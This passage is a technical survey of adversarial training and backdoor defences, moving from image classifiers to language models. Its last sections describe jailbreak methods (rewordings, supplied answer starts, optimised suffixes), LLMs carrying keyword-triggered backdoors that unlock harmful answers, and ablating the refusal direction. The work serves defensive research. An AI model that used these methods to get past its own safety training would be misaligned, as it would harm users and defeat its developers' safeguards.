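Projected gradient descent can fail even with 100 steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two causes. One is a fixed step size, which may suit one network and not another. The other is the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class. If a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.87 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust even though it isn't.

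AutoAttack, which they introduced to avoid such errors, combines four attacks:

- A version of projected gradient descent with the usual loss, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- The same algorithm with a loss based on the gap between the correct class and a wrong one, divided by another gap between the scores, so that multiplying all the scores by 100 changes nothing. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
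- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. None of them needs tuning to a particular network, so researchers can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

Croce and Hein retested 49 networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The defence that restricts a network's hidden space has a robust accuracy of 0.3% on RobustBench, compared with 32.3% in its original paper.

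Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did much better than that. Its robust accuracy fell from the reported 53.04% to 49.12%, and the attack with the rescaled loss alone brought it down to 49.15%. Mądry and colleagues' network fell by a similar amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the gap between the two is about five points under the stronger test. The comparison isn't controlled, because Croce and Hein did not retest the control network, which had received the same amount of extra training on input noise alone. Still, the conclusion would change only if hidden noise accounted for very little of the gap, and there is no sign in the results that the original gain came from a misleading gradient.

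### Why one-step training collapses

The method of Kumari and colleagues requires more computation than multi-step training alone, since it starts from a network trained that way. Park and Lee instead used hidden noise in 2021 to reduce computation by making one-step training work.

One-step training on the input can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), which presents a later method for fast adversarial training, accuracy under multi-step attacks typically drops to zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method climbs quickly.

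The one-step attack assumes that the loss is roughly linear across the whole budget. A network can lower its training loss by learning a curved loss that is low at the points the attack reaches and higher closer to the image, where a multi-step attack will find it. Park and Lee's plots of the loss show this pattern for one-step training from a random starting point. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the limited range of directions that one-step attacks cover.

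### Noise on the input and two hidden layers

Park and Lee's method adds noise to the input and to two hidden layers, at the ends of the first two blocks of a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier. It treats the effects of the noise in each layer as additive, which is valid for small noise by Proposition 1. The method shifts every component by 8/255 in the direction of its gradient's sign, then trains on the result. This takes hardly longer than the fast gradient sign method, because that method needs the same backpropagation pass to compute the pixel gradients.

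To first order, noise changes the loss by the sum of each component times its gradient. When each component is ηₖ times the sign of the gradient, every product is positive, and the sum is ηₖ times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values. Training on the noise thus approximately minimises

L(θ, x, y) + Σ ηₖ‖∇L with respect to hₖ‖₁

where the sum runs over the input and the two hidden layers. The second term penalises networks whose loss reacts strongly to small changes in these layers.

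Park and Lee argue that this also keeps the loss close to linear. They approximate the matrix of second derivatives by the product of the gradient with itself, so a small gradient implies little curvature. The approximation doesn't always hold. In linear regression, a data point with a residual of zero has a gradient of zero, but its squared loss is still curved.

The same derivation applies to noise on the input alone, which is the fast gradient sign method. There it gives a penalty on the input gradient, yet training does collapse. Because the formula depends on the first-order approximation, it can't by itself explain why the approximation stays accurate with noise in the hidden layers but breaks down with noise on the input alone.

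The case for the hidden noise is therefore mainly experimental. After training with it, the loss was almost perfectly linear in the direction of the attack, and the gradients at all three places were smaller than with the other methods. Without the hidden noise, the method is just the fast gradient sign method, and accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent fell from 47.06% to 0.01%. Reducing the input step by a tenth, to check whether smaller steps would be enough, raised accuracy to only 3.09%.

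The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, all with the same architecture.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 84.9 | 48.65 | 383 |
| One step, with gradient alignment | 82.9 | 46.22 | 298 |
| One step, on input and two hidden layers | 85.9 | 44.62 | 105 |
| One step, from a random starting point | 90.8 | 0.44 | 100 |
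| One step | 87.4 | 0.00 | 101 |

Gradient alignment, a penalty that keeps the input gradients at neighbouring points similar, also prevents the collapse but takes almost three times as long. Robust accuracy with hidden noise was four points lower than with multi-step training, but training took a little over a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 3.0 and 2.4 points lower, again in about a quarter of the time.

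The zeros in the table depend on the training settings. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions, averaging the weights during training and keeping the version that did best on held-out images. The plain fast gradient sign method then reached 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Careful training can thus reduce the failure that hidden noise prevents, but cannot eliminate it.

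### Early layers and deep layers

Robust accuracy depended decisively on where Park and Lee put the hidden noise. When they moved it from the first two blocks to the two deepest ones, robust accuracy was 0.00% under both projected gradient descent and AutoAttack. All these networks also trained on input noise, and one-step input training without any hidden noise gives the same result, so the deep noise failed to prevent the collapse but did not cause it.

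With noise on all four blocks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.58%, a percentage point lower than with noise on only the first two, and clean accuracy fell from 85.9% to 81.4%. Park and Lee suspect that so much noise restricts the network too heavily.

They conjecture that the loss has to become linear from an early layer onwards. A penalty on the gradient at an early layer affects every layer above it, because the gradient passes through all of them. Noise on a deep layer constrains only the few layers after it, so the layers below it can still develop the curvature that makes a one-step attack fail.

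This would also explain why Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result at layer 11. In their experiments, multi-step input noise had already made the lower layers robust and kept them so during fine-tuning, so they could add hidden noise where the network was still weak. Park and Lee used only a one-step attack on the input and needed the hidden noise to keep it effective.

Extending the noise to deeper layers seems to improve clean accuracy. In a network from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, perturbing only the layers up to the first pooling layer raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.5%, while perturbing those up to the fifth raised it to 91.3%. A layer that is good to perturb for generalisation may therefore be a poor choice for defence.

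In recent experiments, random noise also worked better in early layers. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injects structured random noise into one layer of an image classifier and retrains the layers after it. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, noise in any of the first three layers consistently worked better than noise in later layers. Random hidden noise did not help in Kumari and colleagues' experiments, but their network had already been adversarially trained, which may have left little room for improvement.

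### Supplement or replacement

Of the three early studies, only the one by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained networks on hidden noise without input noise, and those networks were less robust at larger noise budgets, even under a weak attack. The other two studies always included input noise. Casper and colleagues later also compared hidden noise with input noise on ImageNet, but they focused on kinds of failure that training had not covered. None of this work shows that hidden noise can replace input noise on the standard test, which adds small noise to the pixels.

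Kumari and colleagues raised robust accuracy by about five to seven points by supplementing input training with hidden-layer noise. That is a substantial gain for so little extra training, but other changes can achieve as much without hidden-layer noise. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, multi-step input training had a robust accuracy of 44.33% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 50.49% when they averaged the weights over the course of training. Averaging lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. Their network is smaller than the one Kumari and colleagues used, and whether the two gains would add up is an open question.

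Fast training no longer depends on hidden noise. None of the methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark perturbs hidden layers, yet several one-step methods come close to the accuracy of multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, the best of them are within half a point of multi-step training's 50.49% and take well under half the time. The benchmark doesn't show whether these methods are better than Park and Lee's, because it leaves theirs out and uses a different architecture. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents a one-step method that avoids the collapse by changing the norm that limits the input noise. On the Wide ResNet that Park and Lee used, this method reaches 42.43% under AutoAttack, two points below their result, though the training settings differ.

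Researchers still try to improve robustness through the hidden layers, using other methods as well as added noise. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) introduces a small module that multiplies activations by a factor computed from their size. During training, the network learns from both an amplified and an attenuated version of the activations, and the amplified version serves as an example of what to avoid. This method, too, can be added to existing training, and the paper reports higher robust accuracy when it is combined with several training strategies.

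## Scaling neurons in every layer to find backdoors

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use noise to repair a network that someone else has already trained, whereas the methods described so far use it to train one. Suppose a company downloads an image classifier and suspects that it has a backdoor. For example, the network might label any picture that contains a white square as "cat". The company has the weights and a few hundred clean images, but not the training data. It also doesn't know the trigger (the white square) or the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the network to predict ("cat").

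One way to find a backdoor is to search for its trigger, an input pattern that sends clean images to a single class. The search needs a limit on how much the pattern can change each pixel, which is hard to choose when the trigger is unknown. The usual limit of 8/255 excludes a white square, which changes a few pixels completely, while a much looser one allows patterns that would fool a network with no backdoor. Wu and Wang add that newer triggers can look natural, be invisible or differ from image to image, and they consider such triggers infeasible to reconstruct.

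A trigger has to act through the hidden units, whatever it looks like. Wu and Wang call these units neurons and count each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of their experiments, has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights, so a search over neurons is small enough to work with little data.

### Neurons that are silent on clean images

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes an older defence that also targets neurons. It is based on the observation that some neurons in backdoored networks respond to the trigger but stay close to zero on clean images. The method removes the least active neurons from the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy starts to fall, then briefly trains the network on clean images.

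The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. In a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, fine-pruning reduced this rate from 100% to 0% without lowering clean accuracy. In a speech recogniser, fine-pruning reduced it from 77% to 2%, while training on clean data without pruning left it at 44%. Silent neurons receive almost no gradient from clean data, so further training hardly changes them.

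But Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that also process clean inputs. When they pruned the face recogniser by activity alone, its accuracy on clean images fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. The training step still removed this backdoor because clean images activated the neurons involved.

### Separate factors for weights and bias

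Wu and Wang look for neurons that do harm when something disturbs them, instead of neurons that are inactive. A neuron normally computes σ(w·h + b), where h holds the activations of the layer below, w the neuron's weights and b its bias, a constant. The perturbed neuron computes

σ((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b)

The budget r limits both δ and ξ to values between −r and r. Each neuron has its own pair, and the pairs in all layers are chosen together to maximise the average loss on the clean images.

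Scaling an inactive neuron can activate it only if the weighted sum and the bias have separate factors. If the weighted sum w·h is −3 and the bias is 2, the total is −1 and a ReLU outputs 0. Multiplying both by 1.4 gives −1.4, which is still negative. Multiplying the weighted sum by 0.6 and the bias by 1.4 gives −1.8 + 2.8 = 1, which activates the neuron. If both are negative, no scaling of the neuron itself within this budget can activate it, but scaling in earlier layers might, by changing h.

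A mask on a layer can't activate an inactive neuron in that layer. Adversarial dropout also switches units off completely and chooses a new mask for each image, whereas here the scaling is continuous and all images share it. A shared perturbation suits the search for a backdoor, because a trigger has much the same effect on almost every image. Activating the neurons that respond to the trigger may therefore be an efficient way to raise the loss on hundreds of images at once.

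Wu and Wang mostly use a budget of 0.4. The effects of small scalings in different layers nearly add up, as in the four-unit network, but 0.4 is too large for that. If a value passes through ten neurons and each multiplies it by 1.4, it grows to 29 times the original, while adding the separate effects would give only five times.

### Errors that favour the target class

To test the idea, Wu and Wang compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: a benign network, one backdoored with a fixed trigger, and one backdoored with a trigger that varies from image to image. Both backdoors targeted the class "plane". They searched for the worst scaling with 300 steps of projected gradient descent, using only images without a trigger.

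At every budget tested, the backdoored networks made more errors than the benign one. The benign network's errors tended towards a class unrelated to any attack, while the backdoored networks labelled most of the images they got wrong as planes, so the scaling had produced the backdoor's behaviour without its trigger.

Class imbalance could also have explained the backdoored network's sensitivity to scaling. Planting the fixed trigger meant relabelling some training images as planes, so the network saw 7,250 "planes" and only 4,750 images of each other class. Wu and Wang therefore trained a benign network with the same imbalance, using extra pictures of real planes. Its error rate under scaling was almost the same as that of the ordinary benign network. Another backdoored network, whose attack left the classes balanced, was as fragile as expected and also favoured the target class. The sensitivity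 therefore comes from the backdoor rather than the imbalance.

### From sensitive neurons to pruned ones

A defender with a single suspect network has no benign copy to compare it with. Wu and Wang's method, adversarial neuron pruning, therefore goes straight to the repair. It looks for a pruning mask m, with one entry per neuron, that keeps the network accurate on clean images both with and without the worst scaling:

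min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here w and b are all the network's weights and biases, and L is the average loss on the clean images. The trade-off α sets how much the ordinary loss counts. Wu and Wang use 0.2, so the loss under scaling counts more.

As in the search for adversarial dropout masks, the entries may take any value between 0 and 1 during the optimisation:

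1. Set every mask entry to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and a random scaling within the budget. Move every δ and ξ by r in the direction of the sign of its gradient, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent to lower the weighted sum of the two losses, and clip its entries to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
5. Prune every neuron whose mask entry is below a threshold of 0.2, and restore the others to full strength.

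Pruning sets a neuron's weights to zero but keeps its bias, to avoid further damage to clean accuracy. The neuron then has a constant output, which may not be zero, whereas dropout would set it to zero. No other weight changes, and there is no further training.

The method also has to be adjusted for batch normalisation, which most modern image classifiers use. Batch normalisation brings each channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If the perturbation multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor before this step, the normalisation cancels it. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the learned scale and shift instead, and apply the pruning mask to them too.

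### Results with 500 clean images

The main test covered six attacks on CIFAR-10. The defender had 500 clean images, equal to 1% of the training set. The table gives percentages before repair, after fine-pruning (FP) and after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP).

| Attack | Success before | FP | ANP | Clean accuracy before | FP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard in a corner | 99.97 | 5.34 | 0.45 | 93.73 | 92.18 | 90.20 |
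| Random pattern blended into the image | 100.0 | 65.39 | 0.46 | 94.82 | 92.40 | 93.44 |
| Varying trigger, one target class | 98.49 | 20.73 | 0.88 | 93.89 | 91.57 | 92.62 |
| Varying trigger, a target for each class | 92.88 | 32.36 | 0.86 | 94.10 | 92.28 | 92.79 |
| Checkerboards, labels left correct | 99.94 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 93.78 | 91.91 | 92.67 |
| Wave pattern, labels left correct | 94.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 93.64 | 91.64 | 93.40 |

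On average, adversarial neuron pruning lowered the attack success rate by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning lowered them by 76.33 and 2.00 points. Training on the clean images at a high learning rate, without pruning, lowered attack success by 94.55 points but also reduced clean accuracy by 7.04 points. With only 50 clean images, adversarial neuron pruning kept attack success below 6% for every attack, though clean accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%.

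Part of the advantage over fine-pruning may come from pruning in every layer. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, Wu and Wang removed a backdoor almost completely by pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer. Pruning 150 of the 512 neurons in a later, fully connected layer left a higher attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points. They suspect that the neurons for simple triggers tend to be in early layers, which fine-pruning doesn't prune.

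As a control, setting α = 1 removes the adversarial scaling, so the method optimises the mask for clean accuracy alone. Against the corner checkerboard, no mask entry came close to zero, and attack success stayed high throughout the optimisation. Pruning the neurons with the lowest entries still disabled the backdoor once more than 5% of neurons had been removed, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall sharply because useful neurons were mixed in with the harmful ones. With adversarial scaling, accuracy stayed fairly high as pruning continued.

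A stronger search for the worst scaling doesn't always give a better repair, however. Against the blended pattern, going from one search step to ten reduced attack success from 65.19% to 0.90% with a budget of 0.1, but raised it from 0.46% to 31.34% with a budget of 0.4. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many neurons sensitive, so a thorough search marks too many of them as suspicious. A better search did improve the result when Kumari and colleagues trained on hidden noise, but their aim was to withstand the worst noise. Here the noise only has to separate one group of neurons from the rest.

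### Searching on the input after all

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that adversarial neuron pruning does badly with very few clean images and on small networks with batch normalisation. With ten images, the errors caused by the worst scaling were spread fairly evenly across classes instead of favouring the target class. In a small network with batch normalisation, pruning a neuron removes a whole channel that the network may need for clean images.

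Their method, adversarial weight masking, gives every weight its own mask entry, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can weaken part of a channel without deleting the rest. It also moves the inner search back to the input, looking for the one pattern Δ that does the most harm when added to all the clean images. The search limits the sum of the absolute changes, so Δ can be a strong patch or a faint pattern over the whole image. A further penalty pushes the mask entries towards zero.

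With one clean image per class on CIFAR-10, adversarial neuron pruning left attack success rates of 14% to 76% across five attacks on ResNet-18, with clean accuracy between 50% and 68%. Adversarial weight masking left attack success rates of 9% to 11%, with clean accuracy between 70% and 78%. Chai and Chen consider a defense completely successful when the attack success rate is about 10%, the rate they expect by chance with ten classes. Wu and Wang exclude images that already belong to the target class, so their rates can approach zero and aren't comparable with Chai and Chen's.

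The weight masks account for much of the improvement. Chai and Chen added the parts of their method one at a time, and with ten images the masks alone reduced attack success to between 10% and 19% in six tests. Moving the search to the input then raised clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but attack success fell in three tests and rose in the other three.

The method also worked against an attack that warps the image and has no fixed pattern. An input search can therefore help repair a network without reconstructing the trigger, as long as it finds a pattern that exploits the same weak points. This weakens Wu and Wang's case for avoiding input searches.

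The patterns in this search can be much larger than small input noise, though. The default limit on the sum of changes is 1,000, while changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the maximum amount gives 3,072. Wu and Wang's success is also little evidence of robustness to small noise, because they measured only whether the trigger still worked. A perfect repair would return the network that training without the backdoor would have produced, and ordinary training gives almost no robustness to small noise.

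Liu and colleagues likewise regard adversarial inputs and backdoors as fundamentally different problems. They did not expect defences against adversarial inputs to stop backdoors, because a backdoored network has, in a sense, correctly learned what was in its poisoned training data.

### Retests and surviving backdoors

Later comparisons confirm that adversarial neuron pruning works against the older attacks but also show clear failures. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) tested it on ten attacks with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate after pruning averaged 3.5% for seven of the attacks, but it was 20%, 21% and 77% for the other three, which were more elaborate, and this raised the overall average to 14.31%. The overall average was 60.23% for fine-pruning and 4.03% for the paper's own method.

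Their explanation is that the worst scaling can raise the loss by amplifying a few neurons that strongly influence the backdoor. The search is then unlikely to disturb neurons that contribute less or that serve both the backdoor and the normal task, so the repair tends to miss them.

Choosing the settings may also be harder than Wu and Wang suggest. They found good results for α between 0.1 and 0.6 and for budgets between 0.2 and 0.7, and concluded that the method isn't sensitive to these choices. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of 12 attacks and 16 defences, found that the method performs relatively well whatever share of the training data the attacker has poisoned, except against a few attacks. But it also found that the pruning settings have a very strong effect on attack success and clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tune these settings by measuring attack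 success.

Recent attacks exploit the assumption that backdoor neurons stand out. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), twelve common attacks left prominent neurons that a defender could find, but an attacker can make these neurons less conspicuous. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) reports a backdoor that fine-pruning could not remove without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which studies networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, pruning by activity failed because the backdoor used the same neurons as the network's normal task. The last two results concern pruning inactive neurons, so they don't directly show that adversarial scaling would fail too.

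Evidence from large datasets is also limited. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When they retested a selection on the full ImageNet, only one removed backdoors while keeping clean accuracy high. The selection did not include fine-pruning or adversarial neuron pruning.

Even a low attack success rate doesn't prove that a repair has removed the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which suppressed backdoors later became active again. The paper's own experiments concern overall clean accuracy, the other half of the usual test. On CIFAR-100, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the success rate of a simple trigger to 5.73% and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points, but accuracy on clean images of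 the attacker's target class fell by 52 points.

A likely reason is that some of the neurons that push triggered images towards the target class also help the network recognise genuine members of it. The target class lost no accuracy in the same test on traffic signs. Where the damage does occur, it is easy to overlook, because a 52-point loss in one of a hundred equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by about half a point.

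## Noise on the hidden states of language models

An attacker can change a picture slightly because pixels are numbers. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, so a user can only add, remove or replace whole tokens. The number of possible changes grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the choice of a token has no gradient. Searching for the worst prompt therefore takes far more computation than searching for the worst noise on a picture.

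Most researchers avoid this search by adding noise to the embeddings, whose gradients are easy to compute. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model first looks up for each token. Casper and colleagues point out that the embeddings are already the model's first hidden state. In a language model, "input" noise and hidden noise therefore differ only in depth, and a user who types text can't directly produce either.

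The goal is different too. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so a fair test also has to measure over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### The same noise, before or after the lower layers

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers don't know about, such as backdoors and new kinds of attack. They split a network into a lower part f and an upper part g and compared two ways of training it:

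Input noise: min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y) ]

Hidden noise: min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The formulas differ only in whether the noise is applied before or after f. Both methods limit the size of δ and use projected gradient descent to find the noise.

The argument for adding adversarial noise to hidden states is that the lower layers gradually turn the input into a more compressed and abstract representation of the concepts the network uses. An input that triggers a rare failure may be almost impossible to find, but the failure depends on some pattern of hidden activations, and a small change to the hidden states in the right direction may produce that pattern. The experiments test whether the method works but do not test this explanation.

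Hidden units don't share a scale, so Casper and colleagues also tried a distance measure that corrects for this, but it made no clear difference. They clip the perturbed activations to the range across all units in the batch, which does little to restrain a unit that normally varies much less than the others.

As a control, other models were trained with random noise of the same size on the hidden layer, to separate the effect of a harmful direction from the effect of noise in general.

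### Images, classified text and generated text

For each task, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a network and then trained it further on clean data with one of the three kinds of noise. They varied the budget and saved each network at several stages. They then compared the saved networks on clean and robust performance and drew a frontier through those that no other network beat on both measures. A larger area under the frontier means a better choice of trade-offs.

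On ImageNet, they tested 18 kinds of attack not used in training, leaving out the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Hidden noise increased the area 68% more than input noise did. The difference was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by something that occurs naturally in photographs, such as a particular object. Every network on the three frontiers had been trained with hidden noise.

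Input noise was a weak baseline on the unseen attacks, because it made most of the saved networks less robust to them. Casper and colleagues also deliberately excluded the standard test with small pixel noise, so the result does not cover it.

The hidden noise was added after the last block of a ResNet-50. Only an average over image positions and a weighted sum follow, so apart from the clipping, the noise changes the class scores linearly. Its advantage over input noise therefore didn't require it to pass through further non-linear layers.

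The gains on text were much smaller. One task was to recognise passages that describe someone being injured, and the test included misleading passages written by people. Adding noise to the third of 24 layers gave a gain in area that was 1.1% larger than with embedding noise for the misleading passages and 1.0% larger for backdoors. Hidden noise was best where clean and robust performance were both fairly good, but not along the whole frontier.

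For text generation, Casper and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text that contained backdoors. They then trained it on desirable text alone, with noise on the fourth of its 32 layers, and measured how much of the rest it forgot. On one of the two datasets they used, hidden noise was better than embedding noise at making the model forget undesirable text. On the other, the desirable and undesirable texts were so similar that the model's performance on the two rose and fell together.

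Hidden noise removed the backdoors better on one dataset and embedding noise did on the other, although the backdoors were the same. Some settings made the model reproduce the backdoors' planted text more reliably than before. This also happened with random noise, so the search for harmful directions can't be the only cause.

Casper and colleagues conclude that hidden noise usually gives better trade-offs than input noise but is less predictable and takes more effort to set up. The results are sensitive to the choice of layer. The size of the noise budget is hard to interpret, and they know of no principled way to choose it. They did not test jailbreaks.

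### Embedding noise against jailbreaks

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training on embedding noise protects against jailbreaks written in ordinary tokens. Its method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds separate noise to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. CAT limits the noise to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model, and searches for it with ten gradient steps.

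The noise is targeted, which means that it aims for a particular wrong answer. Each harmful request x comes with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. The search finds the noise that makes ŷ most likely, and the model then trains to minimise

−log P(y | x + δ) + log P(ŷ | x + δ) − log P(y′ | x′)

The first term makes the safe answer more likely under the noise, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations (x′, y′) without noise, because otherwise it may learn to refuse everything.

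The method needs far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on strings of real tokens. R2D2 needs about 128 times as many passes through the model to find one adversarial example, and 299 times as many for the whole training. In tests on five models with between two and seven billion parameters, Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with embedding noise made attacks that use real tokens succeed substantially less often.

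Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier tests for over-refusal. Chat models take input in a set format that marks who is speaking. Earlier tests had used this format for harmful requests but not for measuring general ability. When the team used it for harmless requests too, the R2D2 model often refused them, while models trained on embedding noise refused far fewer.

It isn't obvious why this protection carries over to text, since most perturbed embeddings match no token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for simplified, linear transformers by deriving an upper limit on the error under attacks on the original input. This limit falls as the embedding noise used in training grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result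 for training on adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request. Training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones.

### Targeted noise at four layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied targeted noise to deeper layers. If c is the harmless completion of a harmful request and b the harmful one, the attacker minimises

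−log P(b | noise) − log(1 − P(c | noise))

The model trains on the same loss with b and c exchanged, plus a loss on harmless conversations without noise. Small details of such losses can matter. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried the form log(1 − P) for the harmful answer in their own method, and found no setting that made a model both robust and useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues add noise only at the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and limit its size separately at each layer. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. Park and Lee also perturbed several layers at once, but they calculated all the noise from a single gradient and relied on the effects adding up. Sheshadri and colleagues use projected gradient descent to adjust the noise at the four layers together. They compute each new gradient with the existing noise in place, so the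 search can respond to interactions between layers.

The main test combined this hidden noise with embedding noise. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column compares the number of passes through the model during training.

| Training | Direct requests | Rewording by another model | Start of answer supplied | Optimised suffix | MMLU | Relative passes |
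|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 63.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 63.9 | 1 |
| Refusal training with noise | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 61.3 | 9 |

The four columns after the first give attack success rates. The noise lowered these rates considerably compared with refusal training alone, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

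This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hidden noise from that of the embedding noise. Sheshadri and colleagues did compare the two on Llama-2-7B, where adding hidden noise gave the best average robustness. But with embedding noise alone, no attack succeeded more than 4.3% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

The success rates also depend on the grader, the program that decides whether an answer is harmful. With a different grader, the rewording attack's success rate against the model trained with embedding noise alone rose from 3.0% to 17.7%, though the ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same.

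As in Park and Lee's method, adding the hidden noise took no extra passes. R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes as the hidden-noise method, though only about 36 times as many GPU hours. In most tests, untargeted noise worked about as well as targeted noise or slightly worse, but it was much worse against optimised suffixes and attacks that supply the start of the answer. It also harmed general ability less.

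### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

A target can also help to remove a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five language models in which a secret keyword unlocked harmful answers. They assumed that the defender doesn't know the keyword but has a rough idea of what the backdoor does, and so can provide harmful text as a target for the noise. The defender in Wu and Wang's image experiments knows less than this.

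The backdoor experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO alone did little to remove the five backdoors and made one slightly stronger, but adding targeted hidden noise greatly weakened all five. In one model, a program that scores answers for safety gave an average of −6.95 when the keyword was present. DPO raised this to −1.27, and DPO with hidden noise raised it to 2.78. The model trained with both scored 3.92 without the keyword, so some effect of the backdoor may have remained.

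In earlier experiments, Casper and colleagues used untargeted noise and got mixed results on backdoors. The two sets of experiments also differ in their models, backdoors and losses, so targeting the noise may explain only part of the difference in results.

Sheshadri and colleagues also added hidden noise to two existing methods for making models forget potentially dangerous biology. The models then did worse on tests of that knowledge. But training them repeatedly on just two examples closed 60% of the gap to the original model, compared with 75% when the methods were used without hidden noise. Much of the knowledge must therefore still have been in the models. The researchers say that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that hidden noise removes the parts of a network responsible for unwanted behaviour.

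*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) also uses the method, to stop a model from repeating confidential inputs word for word. A separate monitor is used to catch answers that reveal the same information in other words.

### Deleting a direction

All the methods in this section so far add something to the hidden states. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) instead removes one direction in the residual stream, on which earlier evidence suggests refusal largely depends. To find this direction, Yu and colleagues average the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first.

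If u is a vector of length 1 in this direction, deleting it changes the activations h to

h − (u·h)u

Masking a unit is a special case of deleting a direction. If u points along the unit's axis, the formula sets that unit to zero and leaves the others alone. For example, with h = (3, 1) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). Deleting any other direction is equivalent to rotating the axes so that one lies along u, then masking that coordinate. With u = (0.6, 0.8), u·h is 2.6 and the result is (1.44, −1.08). The weighted sum 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is now zero, although neither unit is.

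Like a mask, the deletion changes nothing if the direction is absent from the activations, and larger activations don't protect against it. The main difference from adversarial dropout is that Yu and colleagues don't search for the worst deletion on each example. They delete the same direction for all harmful requests in a training step, and recalculate it every four steps.

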